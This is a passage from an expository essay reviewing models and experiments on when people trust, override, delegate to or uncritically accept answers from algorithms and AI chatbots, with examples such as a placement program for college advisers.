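Once she distrusts the machine, she relies on her own judgement and biopsies the patients she suspects, whatever the machine recommends. These include some patients for whom it recommended no biopsy, so she can now check both kinds of recommendation. That evidence favours the better machine, and her trust recovers. She follows the machine again, sees results only for its positive recommendations, and loses trust again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends when few enough cases need action, which with the numbers above means fewer than about 40 per cent. If more patients than that need a biopsy, she eventually learns that the machine is better.

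If the machine is worse than she is, the risk that she will come to trust it permanently is greatest when most cases need action, because even a poor machine's positive recommendations will then usually be right. With these numbers, that can happen when more than about 60 per cent of patients need a biopsy.

The doctor can repeatedly overrule a better machine even though she has no dislike of machines and gives equal weight to its successes and failures. An observer would probably mistake this for algorithm aversion. De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a doctor who gives the machine's errors too much weight. Enough such mistrust makes her permanently reject a better machine, but it also protects her from trusting a worse one.

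The result depends on the doctor ignoring the patients she doesn't act on. If she saw every patient's outcome, she would learn which kind of machine she had. She would also learn this without the missing outcomes if she took proper account of the machine's recommendations in those cases, for example how often it agreed with her. The model also assumes that the machine doesn't change over time, and that the doctor always chooses what seems best for the current patient and never experiments.

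A college has a similar problem if it finds out whether students in the regular course pass, but not whether students in the remedial course would have passed the regular one. It could find out more by placing some borderline students at random. Deciding at random which borderline patients get biopsies would be much harder to justify.

De Véricourt and Gurkan also assume that the doctor and the machine make independent errors. In practice, both may rely on much of the same information, which the doctor then counts twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who make this mistake and finds that when the overlap is more than one half, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse. The greater the overlap, the more capable the AI has to be before it helps them.

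People may also overrule a better machine to protect their reputation. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a firm that tries to judge a worker's skill from his forecasts. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, every override would be a sign of skill, so less skilled workers have a reason to override it too. They do so even when their own information is less accurate, which makes the forecasts worse. These workers already know the algorithm is better, so showing them evidence of this wouldn't solve the problem.

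### When a more reliable machine makes people try less

A person's ability to catch errors also depends on how hard they try, and a reliable machine gives them less reason to try. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that must choose a project and can give the final say to an employee or an AI. Some projects are so bad that it is better to do nothing than to pick blindly. The AI identifies the organisation's best project with probability E. The employee identifies what the projects are worth with probability e, which rises with his effort, but he dislikes effort. Whoever has the final say chooses the project they prefer if they have identified it, and otherwise follows the other's recommendation if there is one.

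If the AI has the final say, the employee's work affects the outcome only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. If his favourite project is worth b to him, the benefit of a little more effort is proportional to (1 − E)b. If he has the final say, this benefit is proportional to (1 − βE)b, where β is the fraction of b that he gets from the organisation's favourite project. Since β is at most 1, he works at least as hard when he has the final say. In both cases, he works less as E rises.

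The organisation therefore has a reason to let the employee decide, but then he may choose a project that suits him better than it suits the organisation. Suppose his favourite gives the organisation a fraction α of what its own favourite would. Athey and colleagues show that if the AI's reliability E is at least α, the AI should have the final say, however hard the employee would have worked.

It is easiest to see why an organisation might want a less reliable AI when the employee wants the same project as the organisation, so that it makes no difference who decides. Suppose the cost of his effort rises with its square, and that he would find the project 80 per cent of the time on his own. With an AI, his own success rate falls to 0.8(1 − E), and the chance that at least one of them finds the project is

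E + 0.8(1 − E)².

An AI that finds the project 40 per cent of the time reduces the employee's own success rate to 48 per cent, and together they succeed only 69 per cent of the time. At 75 per cent reliability, the AI makes up for the lost effort, and their joint success rate returns to 80 per cent. At 90 per cent reliability, their joint success rate is 91 per cent. The organisation would therefore do better without an AI that was 60 per cent reliable, but one that was 90 per cent reliable would be well worth having, even though the employee would contribute almost nothing.

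This result depends on the numbers. In the paper's corresponding example, the employee would always find the project on his own, so if the organisation shares his aims, any imperfect AI leaves it worse off. If he would find the project no more than half the time, a more reliable AI never does harm. More generally, Athey and colleagues show that the organisation will always want the most reliable AI if the employee's interests differ enough from its own, or if his effort doesn't respond much to the AI. It would also always use a perfect AI. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which the organisation biases towards projects the employee dislikes so that he works harder to avoid them.

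Several assumptions limit how closely this resembles a check on a placement program. In the basic model, the AI sometimes finds nothing but never recommends the wrong project, so nobody has to catch its mistakes. The employee knows exactly how reliable the AI is, and the organisation can influence his effort only by choosing which AI to use and who decides. A college that could pay or train its advisers to be attentive would have little reason to buy a worse program.

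In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua developed a similar model and tested it by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. Recruiters who received higher-quality AI recommendations spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those who received lower-quality recommendations. But in another model, described by ESMT Berlin (2023), a machine's predictions can increase the time and thought a decision takes, and can also increase some types of error.

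People may also accept answers from a machine that is worse than they are. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who knows how accurate she and the machine are, and who has to make an effort to decide for herself. She accepts the machine's answer if the accuracy she gives up is no more than

cost of effort / (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong).

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows how this can hurt an employer. In its illustrative example, a worker is right 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so the ten-point drop in accuracy from using the AI leaves him 1.4 worse off on average. If delegating saves him effort worth 2, and he is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile, he is 0.6 better off delegating the task unchecked. His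 employer gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure. It also bears part of the burden of his effort, so it benefits somewhat when he delegates, but it still ends up 2.0 worse off. The worker isn't biased or mistaken about the AI, but he has less at stake than his employer.

Paying people for accurate results can motivate them to check a machine's work, but it becomes more expensive as the machine improves. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) model a checker who catches more errors if she tries harder. If she gets a fixed reward for every correct result, extra effort raises her pay only when the machine is wrong. When the machine's error rate falls from 20 to 5 per cent, the reward has to quadruple to keep her trying equally hard. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the amount needed to maintain her effort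 grows without limit as errors become rarer.

One proposal is to plant errors among the machine's outputs. The organisation shows the checker some wrong outputs for which it already knows the right answer, and pays her a bonus for each one she corrects. How hard she tries then depends on the bonus and the number of planted errors, rather than on how often the machine fails by itself. This works only if she cannot tell the planted errors from ordinary cases.

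Yin and colleagues also assume the checker never overrides a correct output, so f is always zero. But a checker who expects planted errors might well become more suspicious of everything. If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, raising the share of errors she corrects from 30 to 60 per cent would add 1.5 percentage points to accuracy. Accuracy would still fall overall if the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides also rose from 2 to 4 per cent, because that would subtract 1.9 points.

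## Experiments on choosing between a human and a better machine

The argument that people will let better machines decide depends on people choosing a machine once they notice that it is better. Psychologists have tested this by offering people a choice between a human forecast and a more accurate machine forecast, and paying them according to how accurate their chosen forecast was. Most people rejected the machine in some of these experiments and chose it in others.

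### People who have seen the machine make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments to find out what causes algorithm aversion. In the first, 361 people in a laboratory at the Wharton School played business school admissions officers. They read facts about real former students, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and forecast how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model used the same facts to forecast the same rankings.

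The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups of about 90. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how each turned out. Another saw the model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results. A third made forecasts and saw both their own results and the model's, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, and the choice applied to all ten. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

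The model forecast better than the participants but was not very accurate. In the paid round, its forecasts were off by an average of 22 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants' forecasts. Across the three experiments that used this task, the model's forecasts had a correlation of .53 with the real results, compared with .16 for the human forecasts. The average participant would have earned $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on their own forecasts, so people who bet on themselves gave up about 40 cents.

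Seeing the model's results made people much less likely to choose it, even when they had just watched it beat them. Judging by the significance test, people who saw both the model's results and their own chose the model about 40 percentage points less often than people who had never seen it perform, assuming that between 30 and 70 per cent of the two groups combined chose it. Seeing their own mistakes did not have a comparable effect on people's willingness to bet on themselves.

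Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. People without any practice guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47 per cent of the time, and that they themselves would do so 37 per cent of the time. The true figures were about 18 and 14 per cent. Participants who had seen both sets of results still overestimated both, putting the model at 37 per cent and themselves at 32. By their own estimates the model was more often accurate, yet people who had seen it perform mostly bet on the human. They gave these estimates after the paid round, so they may have believed something different when they chose.

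Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants in the later experiments to compare people with the model. Participants thought people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, while the model was better at weighing information consistently. This could explain why they forgave a person's mistake more easily, since a person might do better next time and a fixed formula won't. But in the first experiment, participants who practised alongside the model didn't improve on average. They were off by an average of 27 percentiles in both the practice round and the paid round.

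The other four experiments varied the set-up. In one, 206 people saw both sets of results under three payment rules. They were least willing to use the model when they only had to come within 20 percentiles, apparently because the easier target made them more confident in themselves. In another, 354 people chose between the model and a participant from the first experiment. They too were less likely to choose the model if they had seen its results, so pride in one's own forecasts doesn't fully explain the effect.

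The remaining two experiments recruited 410 and 1,036 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants ranked American states by number of departing air passengers. The model's average error was about half theirs, a much bigger lead than in the admissions task. Seeing the model's results still made people less likely to choose it, but only by about 13 and 15 percentage points on the same rough calculation. In the smaller experiment, the effect was not statistically clear among people who had seen the model do better.

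A larger lead may therefore weaken algorithm aversion, which would help the argument as machines improve. The experiments can't establish this, because the airline task also used different people and a single paid forecast instead of ten. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledged that a large enough lead would presumably win people over, but they didn't know how large it would have to be.

### Letting people change the answer

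Participants in these experiments had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could alter its forecasts. They asked 288 people in a laboratory to forecast how 20 real high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. The researchers told everyone that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

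Only 32 per cent of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it, and when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73 per cent did. Both of these groups made more accurate forecasts and earned more than the first group, because more of them used the model. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. They also did better than the first group, and their forecasts stayed within about 8 percentiles of the model's on average.

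A second experiment, with 816 online workers, tested how much freedom to adjust a model's forecasts people needed before they would choose to use it. When they couldn't change the forecasts at all, 47 per cent chose the model. When they could change them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, 71 per cent chose it, and with a limit of 2 percentiles, 68 per cent did. People in the last group changed the forecasts by 1.3 percentiles on average, less than they were allowed. They seem to have wanted some say in the result without caring much how large it was.

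People also prefer to keep some control when the forecasts come from another person. In a further experiment with about 2,000 people, the researchers offered some participants the model's forecasts and others those of a past participant, and described both as equally accurate. Being able to change the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who accepted the model from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who accepted the other person from 21 to 41 per cent. Since more people accepted the model than the person in both cases, much of what looks like aversion to algorithms in these experiments may be reluctance to let anyone else decide.

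People who agree to use a model can still spoil its forecasts by changing them. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues described a version of the experiment with the airline task and 1,040 online workers. When people could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts, the share who chose the model rose from 47 to 77 per cent, but the group's forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who couldn't make any changes. Some people made large changes that cancelled the benefit of using the model more often. People who could move each forecast by no more than five ranks did somewhat better. A college that lets advisers override half of the program's placements may win their cooperation without getting better placements.

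### What control costs

People gave up some accuracy for control in the third experiment of the published follow-up. Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 online workers make ten forecasts by using the model alone, changing its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, or changing them freely. After learning how well they had done, the participants chose a method for ten more forecasts. At least 80 per cent of every group chose to use the model in some way, and most wanted to be able to change its forecasts.

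| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.5 |

Among these people, those with limited control over the forecasts were as accurate as the model alone, while those with unlimited control were about two percentiles less accurate. People picked their own method, so careless forecasters may have been more common in some groups. But in the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods at random, people who could change the forecasts freely also did worse than people who had to use the model alone, though they were more satisfied.

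Whether an organisation should accept this cost depends on how many people would otherwise refuse the model. Let s be the share who use it when they can't change anything, and s′ the share who use it when they can. Let m be the model's average error, e the error of people who forecast alone, and d the error that people add by changing the model's forecasts. Allowing changes reduces the overall error if

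d < (1 − s/s′)(e − m).

With the shares from the second experiment (47 and 70 per cent) and the errors in the table, d has to be below about 2.1 percentiles. It is well below that limit for small changes and only just below it for unlimited changes. If everyone sees the model's forecast before making their own, s′ is effectively 100 per cent and the limit rises to 3.3, so even unlimited changes would leave the organisation better off. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from two different experiments.

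If the organisation can impose the model, however, s is already 100 per cent and the right-hand side can't be above zero. Allowing changes would then increase accuracy only if the changes themselves improved the forecasts. Some people will have information the model lacks. An adviser may know that a student took the test with a fever, but being allowed to move the forecast by two percentiles won't let them correct an error of forty. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may be a bad idea where forecasters know something important that the model doesn't.

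Letting people change a model's forecasts may also make them more willing to use the model alone later. In the second round, 30 per cent of those who had been able to change the forecasts in the first chose to use the model alone, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. People who had changed the forecasts also thought better of the model relative to themselves. The comparison is imperfect because those who had to use the model alone in the first round made no forecasts, so they never saw how badly they would have done.

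Most people in these experiments accepted being able to move a forecast by only two percentiles, which is little more than the illusion of control that Jamais Cascio predicted. This is good news for a manager who wants staff to use a better model, but less reassuring for anyone who hopes that people will keep control of important decisions.

### When people prefer advice from an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), argued that many researchers had misread the earlier work as showing a general dislike of algorithms. Most of their experiments were about advice. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

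weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone first guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and settles on 153, she has given the advice a weight of 50 per cent. The weight is zero if she ignores the advice and 100 per cent if she adopts it.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, a pound below his actual weight. The researchers told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged those guesses. People gave the advice a weight of 45 per cent when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30 per cent when they thought it came from other people.

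People also gave more weight to the machine's advice in tasks that seem less suited to a machine. When 215 people forecast the positions of songs in the American pop charts, the weights were 37 per cent for the machine's advice and 21 per cent for human advice. When 286 people predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger would find a possible date, the weights were 38 and 26 per cent. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for researchers who study decisions, to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

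In another experiment, some participants chose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, and 75 per cent chose the algorithm. People therefore still prefer algorithmic advice when they compare the two directly.

But people can prefer an algorithm and still make too little use of it. In another test, with 671 people, the researchers described the advice either as one earlier participant's guess or as the output of an algorithm that drew on 314 people's guesses. To be as accurate as possible, someone should normally give a weight of about 50 per cent to another person's guess and nearly 100 per cent to the combined guess of 314 people. Participants gave the person's guess a weight of 24 per cent and the algorithm's 34 per cent, so they fell short by about 26 percentage points for the person and 66 for the algorithm.

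The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues and asked 403 people to choose which forecast should determine their bonus. None of them had seen the model perform. 88 per cent chose the model over another participant, and 66 per cent chose it over themselves. People were about equally confident in the model in both cases, but they were more confident in themselves than in another participant.

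The preference for advice from algorithms also weakened among experts. Logg and colleagues gave the weight task and three forecasts to 301 online workers and 70 professionals in US national security. The forecasts were about Tesla's sales, sanctions in response to a cyber attack, and when Britain would formally start to leave the European Union. The online workers relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people, while the professionals relied little on either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the online workers' forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'.

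That last result is weak evidence that ignoring algorithms makes experts less accurate. It covers only three events, and the advice on one of them was bad, since it gave a 12 per cent chance to sanctions that did happen. The two groups differed in age and sex as well as expertise. The finding that the professionals discounted all advice is stronger, and suggests they were sure of themselves and had no special objection to machines.

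### Why the results differ

The two groups of researchers found mostly similar results and disagree mainly about what to call the overall pattern. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst and colleagues' original experiments, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were about evenly split.

| Alternative to the model | What people knew about the model | Changes allowed | Share choosing the model | Experiment by |
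|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | A favourable description | None | 88% | Logg and colleagues |
| Own forecast | A favourable description | None | 66% | Logg and colleagues |
| Own forecasts | Its average error | None | 32% in the laboratory, 47% online | Dietvorst and colleagues |
| Own forecasts | Its average error | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | Dietvorst and colleagues |

The tasks and participants differed between rows, so the gaps don't measure the effect of any single change. But in experiments that varied one thing at a time, people also used a better machine less after seeing its mistakes, less when it would replace their own judgement instead of a stranger's, and more when they could alter its answer.

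The experiments make algorithm aversion a weaker objection to the argument than its name suggests. A college that buys a placement program may never show advisers a list of its errors, and it will probably let them make some changes. The students the program places are giving up an adviser's judgement, not their own. The experiments suggest that people would accept the program under each of these conditions. The objection is stronger for a professional who receives prompt feedback, sees the machine fail and has to choose between its judgement and hers.

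These findings also give us less reason to expect that people will hand decisions only to machines that decide well. Logg and colleagues' participants favoured advice because it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, though they knew little about how the algorithm worked. Most of the advice happened to be good, but the label would presumably have led them to give more weight to bad advice too.

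### Choosing which cases to hand over

A person can also delegate some decisions and keep others. This should work better than delegating everything if the person gets some cases right that the machine gets wrong, and can tell which ones. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can do this in three experiments with 1,506 participants recruited online.

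People in one experiment had to identify what 100 photographs showed, choosing each time from ten categories such as breeds of dog. Those working alone were right 72 per cent of the time, and an image-recognition program 77 per cent. A third group could press a button to pass any image to the program. The researchers had told them how accurate it was, and paid them for every correct answer, whether it was theirs or the program's. This group scored 74 per cent, which was not clearly better than people working alone and was below the 77 per cent they would have scored by passing every image to the program.

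They could have done much better. If the errors of people and program were independent, a person who always knew which one to trust would be right about 93 per cent of the time. The participants delegated sensibly among the easier images, passing on more of those that people often got wrong. But among the images that fewer than 70 per cent of people could identify, they were no more likely to delegate the hardest ones than the others.

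In the second experiment, Fügener and colleagues told some participants after each of the first 50 images whether they had been right. This feedback did not change how much they delegated afterwards or how well they did. The button did help this time. People who had it passed on about a fifth of the images and were right about five percentage points more often than people without it.

In the third experiment, the researchers asked people to rate how certain they were about each image. They advised one group to delegate every image they weren't fully certain about. The share of images delegated rose from 13 to 34 per cent, but accuracy rose by only about two percentage points, which could have been chance. Delegating the same number of extra images at random would have raised accuracy by about one point, since the program was right about five percentage points more often than people were.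 For a third group, the computer delegated the uncertain images automatically, and the results were much the same.

The ratings explain why the advice helped so little. People delegated the images they found hard, as the researchers had asked, but some images that most people got wrong looked easy to them, so they kept those and answered incorrectly. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, a working version of the later journal article, rules out algorithm aversion as the explanation, because people tried to follow the advice and seemed to appreciate the program's help. They misjudged their own abilities, and telling them that the machine is better on average, or making them like it more, would not correct that.

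The best results came from having the program delegate to people instead of the reverse. The program answered when its confidence score was above 72 per cent, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise passed the image to a person. The pairs were right 87 per cent of the time on average, and only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the program alone. The researchers calculated these scores afterwards from people's answers to all 100 images, so they didn't test how people perform when they receive only the hard ones. People might get tired of them, or might try harder.

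*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, the published article, likewise reports that joint performance improved only when the machine delegated to people. This is a reason for a college to send advisers only the placements the program is uncertain about, provided that the program's confidence predicts its accuracy as well as the machine's did with these photographs. But advisers may know more about which students they understand well than online workers know about dog breeds.

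In this arrangement, people keep some of the work and contribute to a result that neither they nor the machine could reach alone, but the machine chooses which cases they decide. The accuracy figures don't measure this drawback. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge it as a loss of control, though they also suggest that people might enjoy being spared the easy cases. An adviser who sees only the students who are difficult for the program would lose touch with the ordinary ones, and might not notice if the program started to place them wrongly.

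### What one session cannot show

In most of these experiments people made a single choice, and no session lasted much longer than an hour. The closest to repeated use was the follow-up experiment in which people made ten forecasts, received feedback and chose again. An adviser might work with a placement program for ten years. If she saw it make a few mistakes in the first week, she might distrust it permanently, or she might come to trust it again after several hundred good placements. An experiment that ends after 20 forecasts gives little reason to expect one outcome over the other.

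The experiments are also poorly suited to detecting whether people come to rely on a machine out of habit. In the original experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who chose the model still had to enter their own forecasts, so delegating saved them no work. Outside the laboratory, saving work is one of the main reasons to delegate. A busy adviser may begin by reading every file, then read only the unusual ones, and eventually approve whatever the program recommends, without ever deciding to trust it. These experiments on choice did not measure whether people check a machine's answers at all when they are free to accept them.

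Feedback in the laboratory was also unusually good. Participants who practised learned the true result within seconds, whereas a real admissions officer waits years to find out how students do and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. If people avoid machines because they have seen them make mistakes, slow and incomplete feedback should make aversion less common at work. But it also makes it harder for people to learn that a machine is better, as in the model of the doctor and her biopsies.

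The experiments almost entirely leave out institutional pressure. Participants chose for themselves, with no manager, colleagues or professional reputation to consider. At a college, the person who buys the program may never use it, and the advisers who use it may have had no say in the purchase. An adviser may follow a recommendation she thinks is wrong because overriding it means filling in a form and answering for the result. Another may override a good recommendation because her colleagues think following the program is lazy. The experiments measure private preferences, which may have little effect on what either adviser does.

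The experiments also leave out competition, which could make delegating to machines common in a market even if most people in it would choose their own judgement over a machine's in a laboratory.

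## Experiments on accepting machine answers without checking

People can give up a decision by asking a chatbot a question and writing down its answer as their own, without choosing between their own judgement and the machine's. Researchers have measured how often this happens by making the chatbot give wrong answers and counting how many people accept them.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

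Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test in their preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a correct one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think at first that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

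In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone in a laboratory, and 238 solved them with ChatGPT built into the survey. The second group could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. It gave a short explanation in both cases.

Participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. They followed its answer 93 per cent of the time when it was right and 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. These last two figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it.

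The 80 per cent figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, every 100 wrong answers it gave reduced the number of correct solutions by about 27, and every 100 right answers increased it by about 46.

People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone. Their confidence didn't clearly fall when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. But people working alone were already far too confident, since they solved fewer than half of the puzzles.

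A second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who rarely or never used the chatbot, the time limit reduced the share of correct answers from 52 to 34 per cent, so rushed people have more to gain from a good machine. Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71 per cent of the puzzles when it was right, but only 12 per cent when it was wrong.

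### What rewards and feedback changed

In the third experiment, 450 people solved puzzles online. Shaw and Nave paid about half of them 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92 per cent compared with 88, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

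People with rewards and feedback also did much better without the chatbot, on the one puzzle that each participant had to solve alone. Whether access to the chatbot helps overall depends on how often it is right. If it is right a share a of the time, people in the first experiment should solve

71.0a + 31.5(1 − a)

per cent of the puzzles. This is above the 45.8 per cent that people managed alone whenever a is more than about 0.36. The table gives the same calculation for the third experiment.

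| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | How often AI must be right to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The last column rests on the doubtful assumption that people would react to individual answers the same way if the chatbot were more or less reliable. Still, a chatbot that was right about half the time raised overall accuracy in the two groups without rewards, but made almost no difference in the group that had a reason to think hard.

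The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The money gave people a reason to try, while the feedback also let them discover that the chatbot was unreliable. A college that wanted its advisers to check a program more carefully would need to know which mattered, because paying for accuracy is easier than finding out promptly whether a placement was right.

### Offloading and surrender

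Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a limited mental task to a tool but stays in charge of the reasoning. An adviser who uses a calculator to average a student's grades, and then decides where to place her, has offloaded the arithmetic. If he pastes her file into a chatbot and copies the course it recommends, he has surrendered the decision. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) notes that calculators rarely allow this kind of surrender because the user still has to work out what to calculate.

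The distinction between surrender and offloading is clearer in theory than in the experiments. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following its answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading. Of these cases, 73 per cent were surrender and 20 per cent were offloading. In the remaining 7 per cent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

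This measures the result, not how carefully people thought. It would count someone as having surrendered even if they had worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. It also leaves out the cases in which the chatbot was right, so it would miss anyone who accepted a correct answer without reading the explanation. A better measure would record whether people tried the puzzle themselves or checked the reasoning.

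People were more likely to follow wrong answers if they said they trusted AI, and less likely if they scored higher on a short intelligence test. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have influenced it. They suggest that fluent, confident answers make people less inclined to check. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Freire, Nahon and colleagues similarly argue that coherent language gives people the impression of a mind that understands. These experiments didn't vary how the chatbot wrote, so they don't directly support either idea.

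### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people who are unsure still decline to answer when an AI answer is available. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, and the model they used almost always answered incorrectly.

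In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a near-repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining, but counted a hesitant guess as an answer.

The other three experiments added stakes for some participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. These are the results of the experiment in which people were reminded of these stakes before every question:

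| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, stakes | 41% | 27% |
| AI, no stakes | 2% | 11% |
| AI, stakes | 8% | 16% |

Stakes made people with access to the AI consult it less, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They also answered more questions correctly, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without access. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would do less to make people decline when AI was available, but the effect was modest and similar in both groups.

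Under this payment rule, answering a question makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above one half. People without the AI got 27 per cent of the questions right and 32 per cent wrong, and lost about half a cent per question. People with the AI got 16 per cent right and 76 per cent wrong, and lost about six cents per question, so they would have done better to leave every question blank.

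The participants probably didn't know how badly they were doing. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with nothing at stake rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people declined it about as rarely as when they had to ask for it. This matters because search engines and office software now display AI answers that users didn't request.

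### When it is reasonable not to check

When a machine is usually right, checking its answers may not be worth the time, as with the adviser who reviews a reliable placement program. Someone who sensibly decides not to check a chatbot's answers in a film quiz will accept all of its errors. So we can't conclude that people are irrational just from the share of wrong answers they follow.

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender may be the best policy when a machine is statistically better. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that following AI advice is usually rational, and say they made the AI give wrong advice for this reason. They argue that people couldn't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the advice was bad.

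That argument confuses how reliable the AI was with how reliable people had reason to think it was. Participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. When the researchers tried the same questions on newer models, those models were often right on all but the hardest. A participant used to such models had some reason to expect a good answer, and little reason to prefer a guess she had little confidence in. With an AI that was usually right, saying "I don't know" less often would have been an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that they haven't tested whether people would stop declining to the same degree with such an AI.

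The evidence for unreasonable reliance is stronger in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where people had money at stake and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. But seven puzzles gave them little chance to learn how unreliable the chatbot was, and some people may have been bad enough at the puzzles that they were right to prefer its answers to their own.

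A different design could distinguish sensible trust from uncritical acceptance. Suppose researchers first measured how well people solve such puzzles alone, and found that they were right 65 per cent of the time. They could then give one group a chatbot that is right 60 per cent of the time and another group a chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time. They would tell each group its chatbot's true accuracy and let participants confirm it in practice rounds. Participants would earn money for correct answers and could take a few seconds to open a worked solution, so the researchers could see who checked the chatbot's answers.

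Sensible people would check the weaker chatbot far more often, and would check both more often when the reward was larger. If the two groups checked equally rarely, whatever the reward, that would be good evidence of surrender. Participants would also have to be able to recognise some of the wrong answers from what they already knew, because missing an error that nobody could have spotted isn't carelessness.

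People also stop checking for reasons that have little to do with how accurate the machine is. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who let AI make their decisions because they felt unprepared, had deadlines they couldn't control, and were expected to use it. This made them rely on AI more, and some described an emotional toll afterwards. Other students never handed over their decisions, or went back to making their own. These are the students' own accounts, so they can't establish how common each outcome is, but they are evidence that growing reliance can be reversed.

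### Delegating dishonesty

Sometimes people hand a decision to a machine because they would rather not make it themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a die in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants saw ten rolls and received one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program report them.

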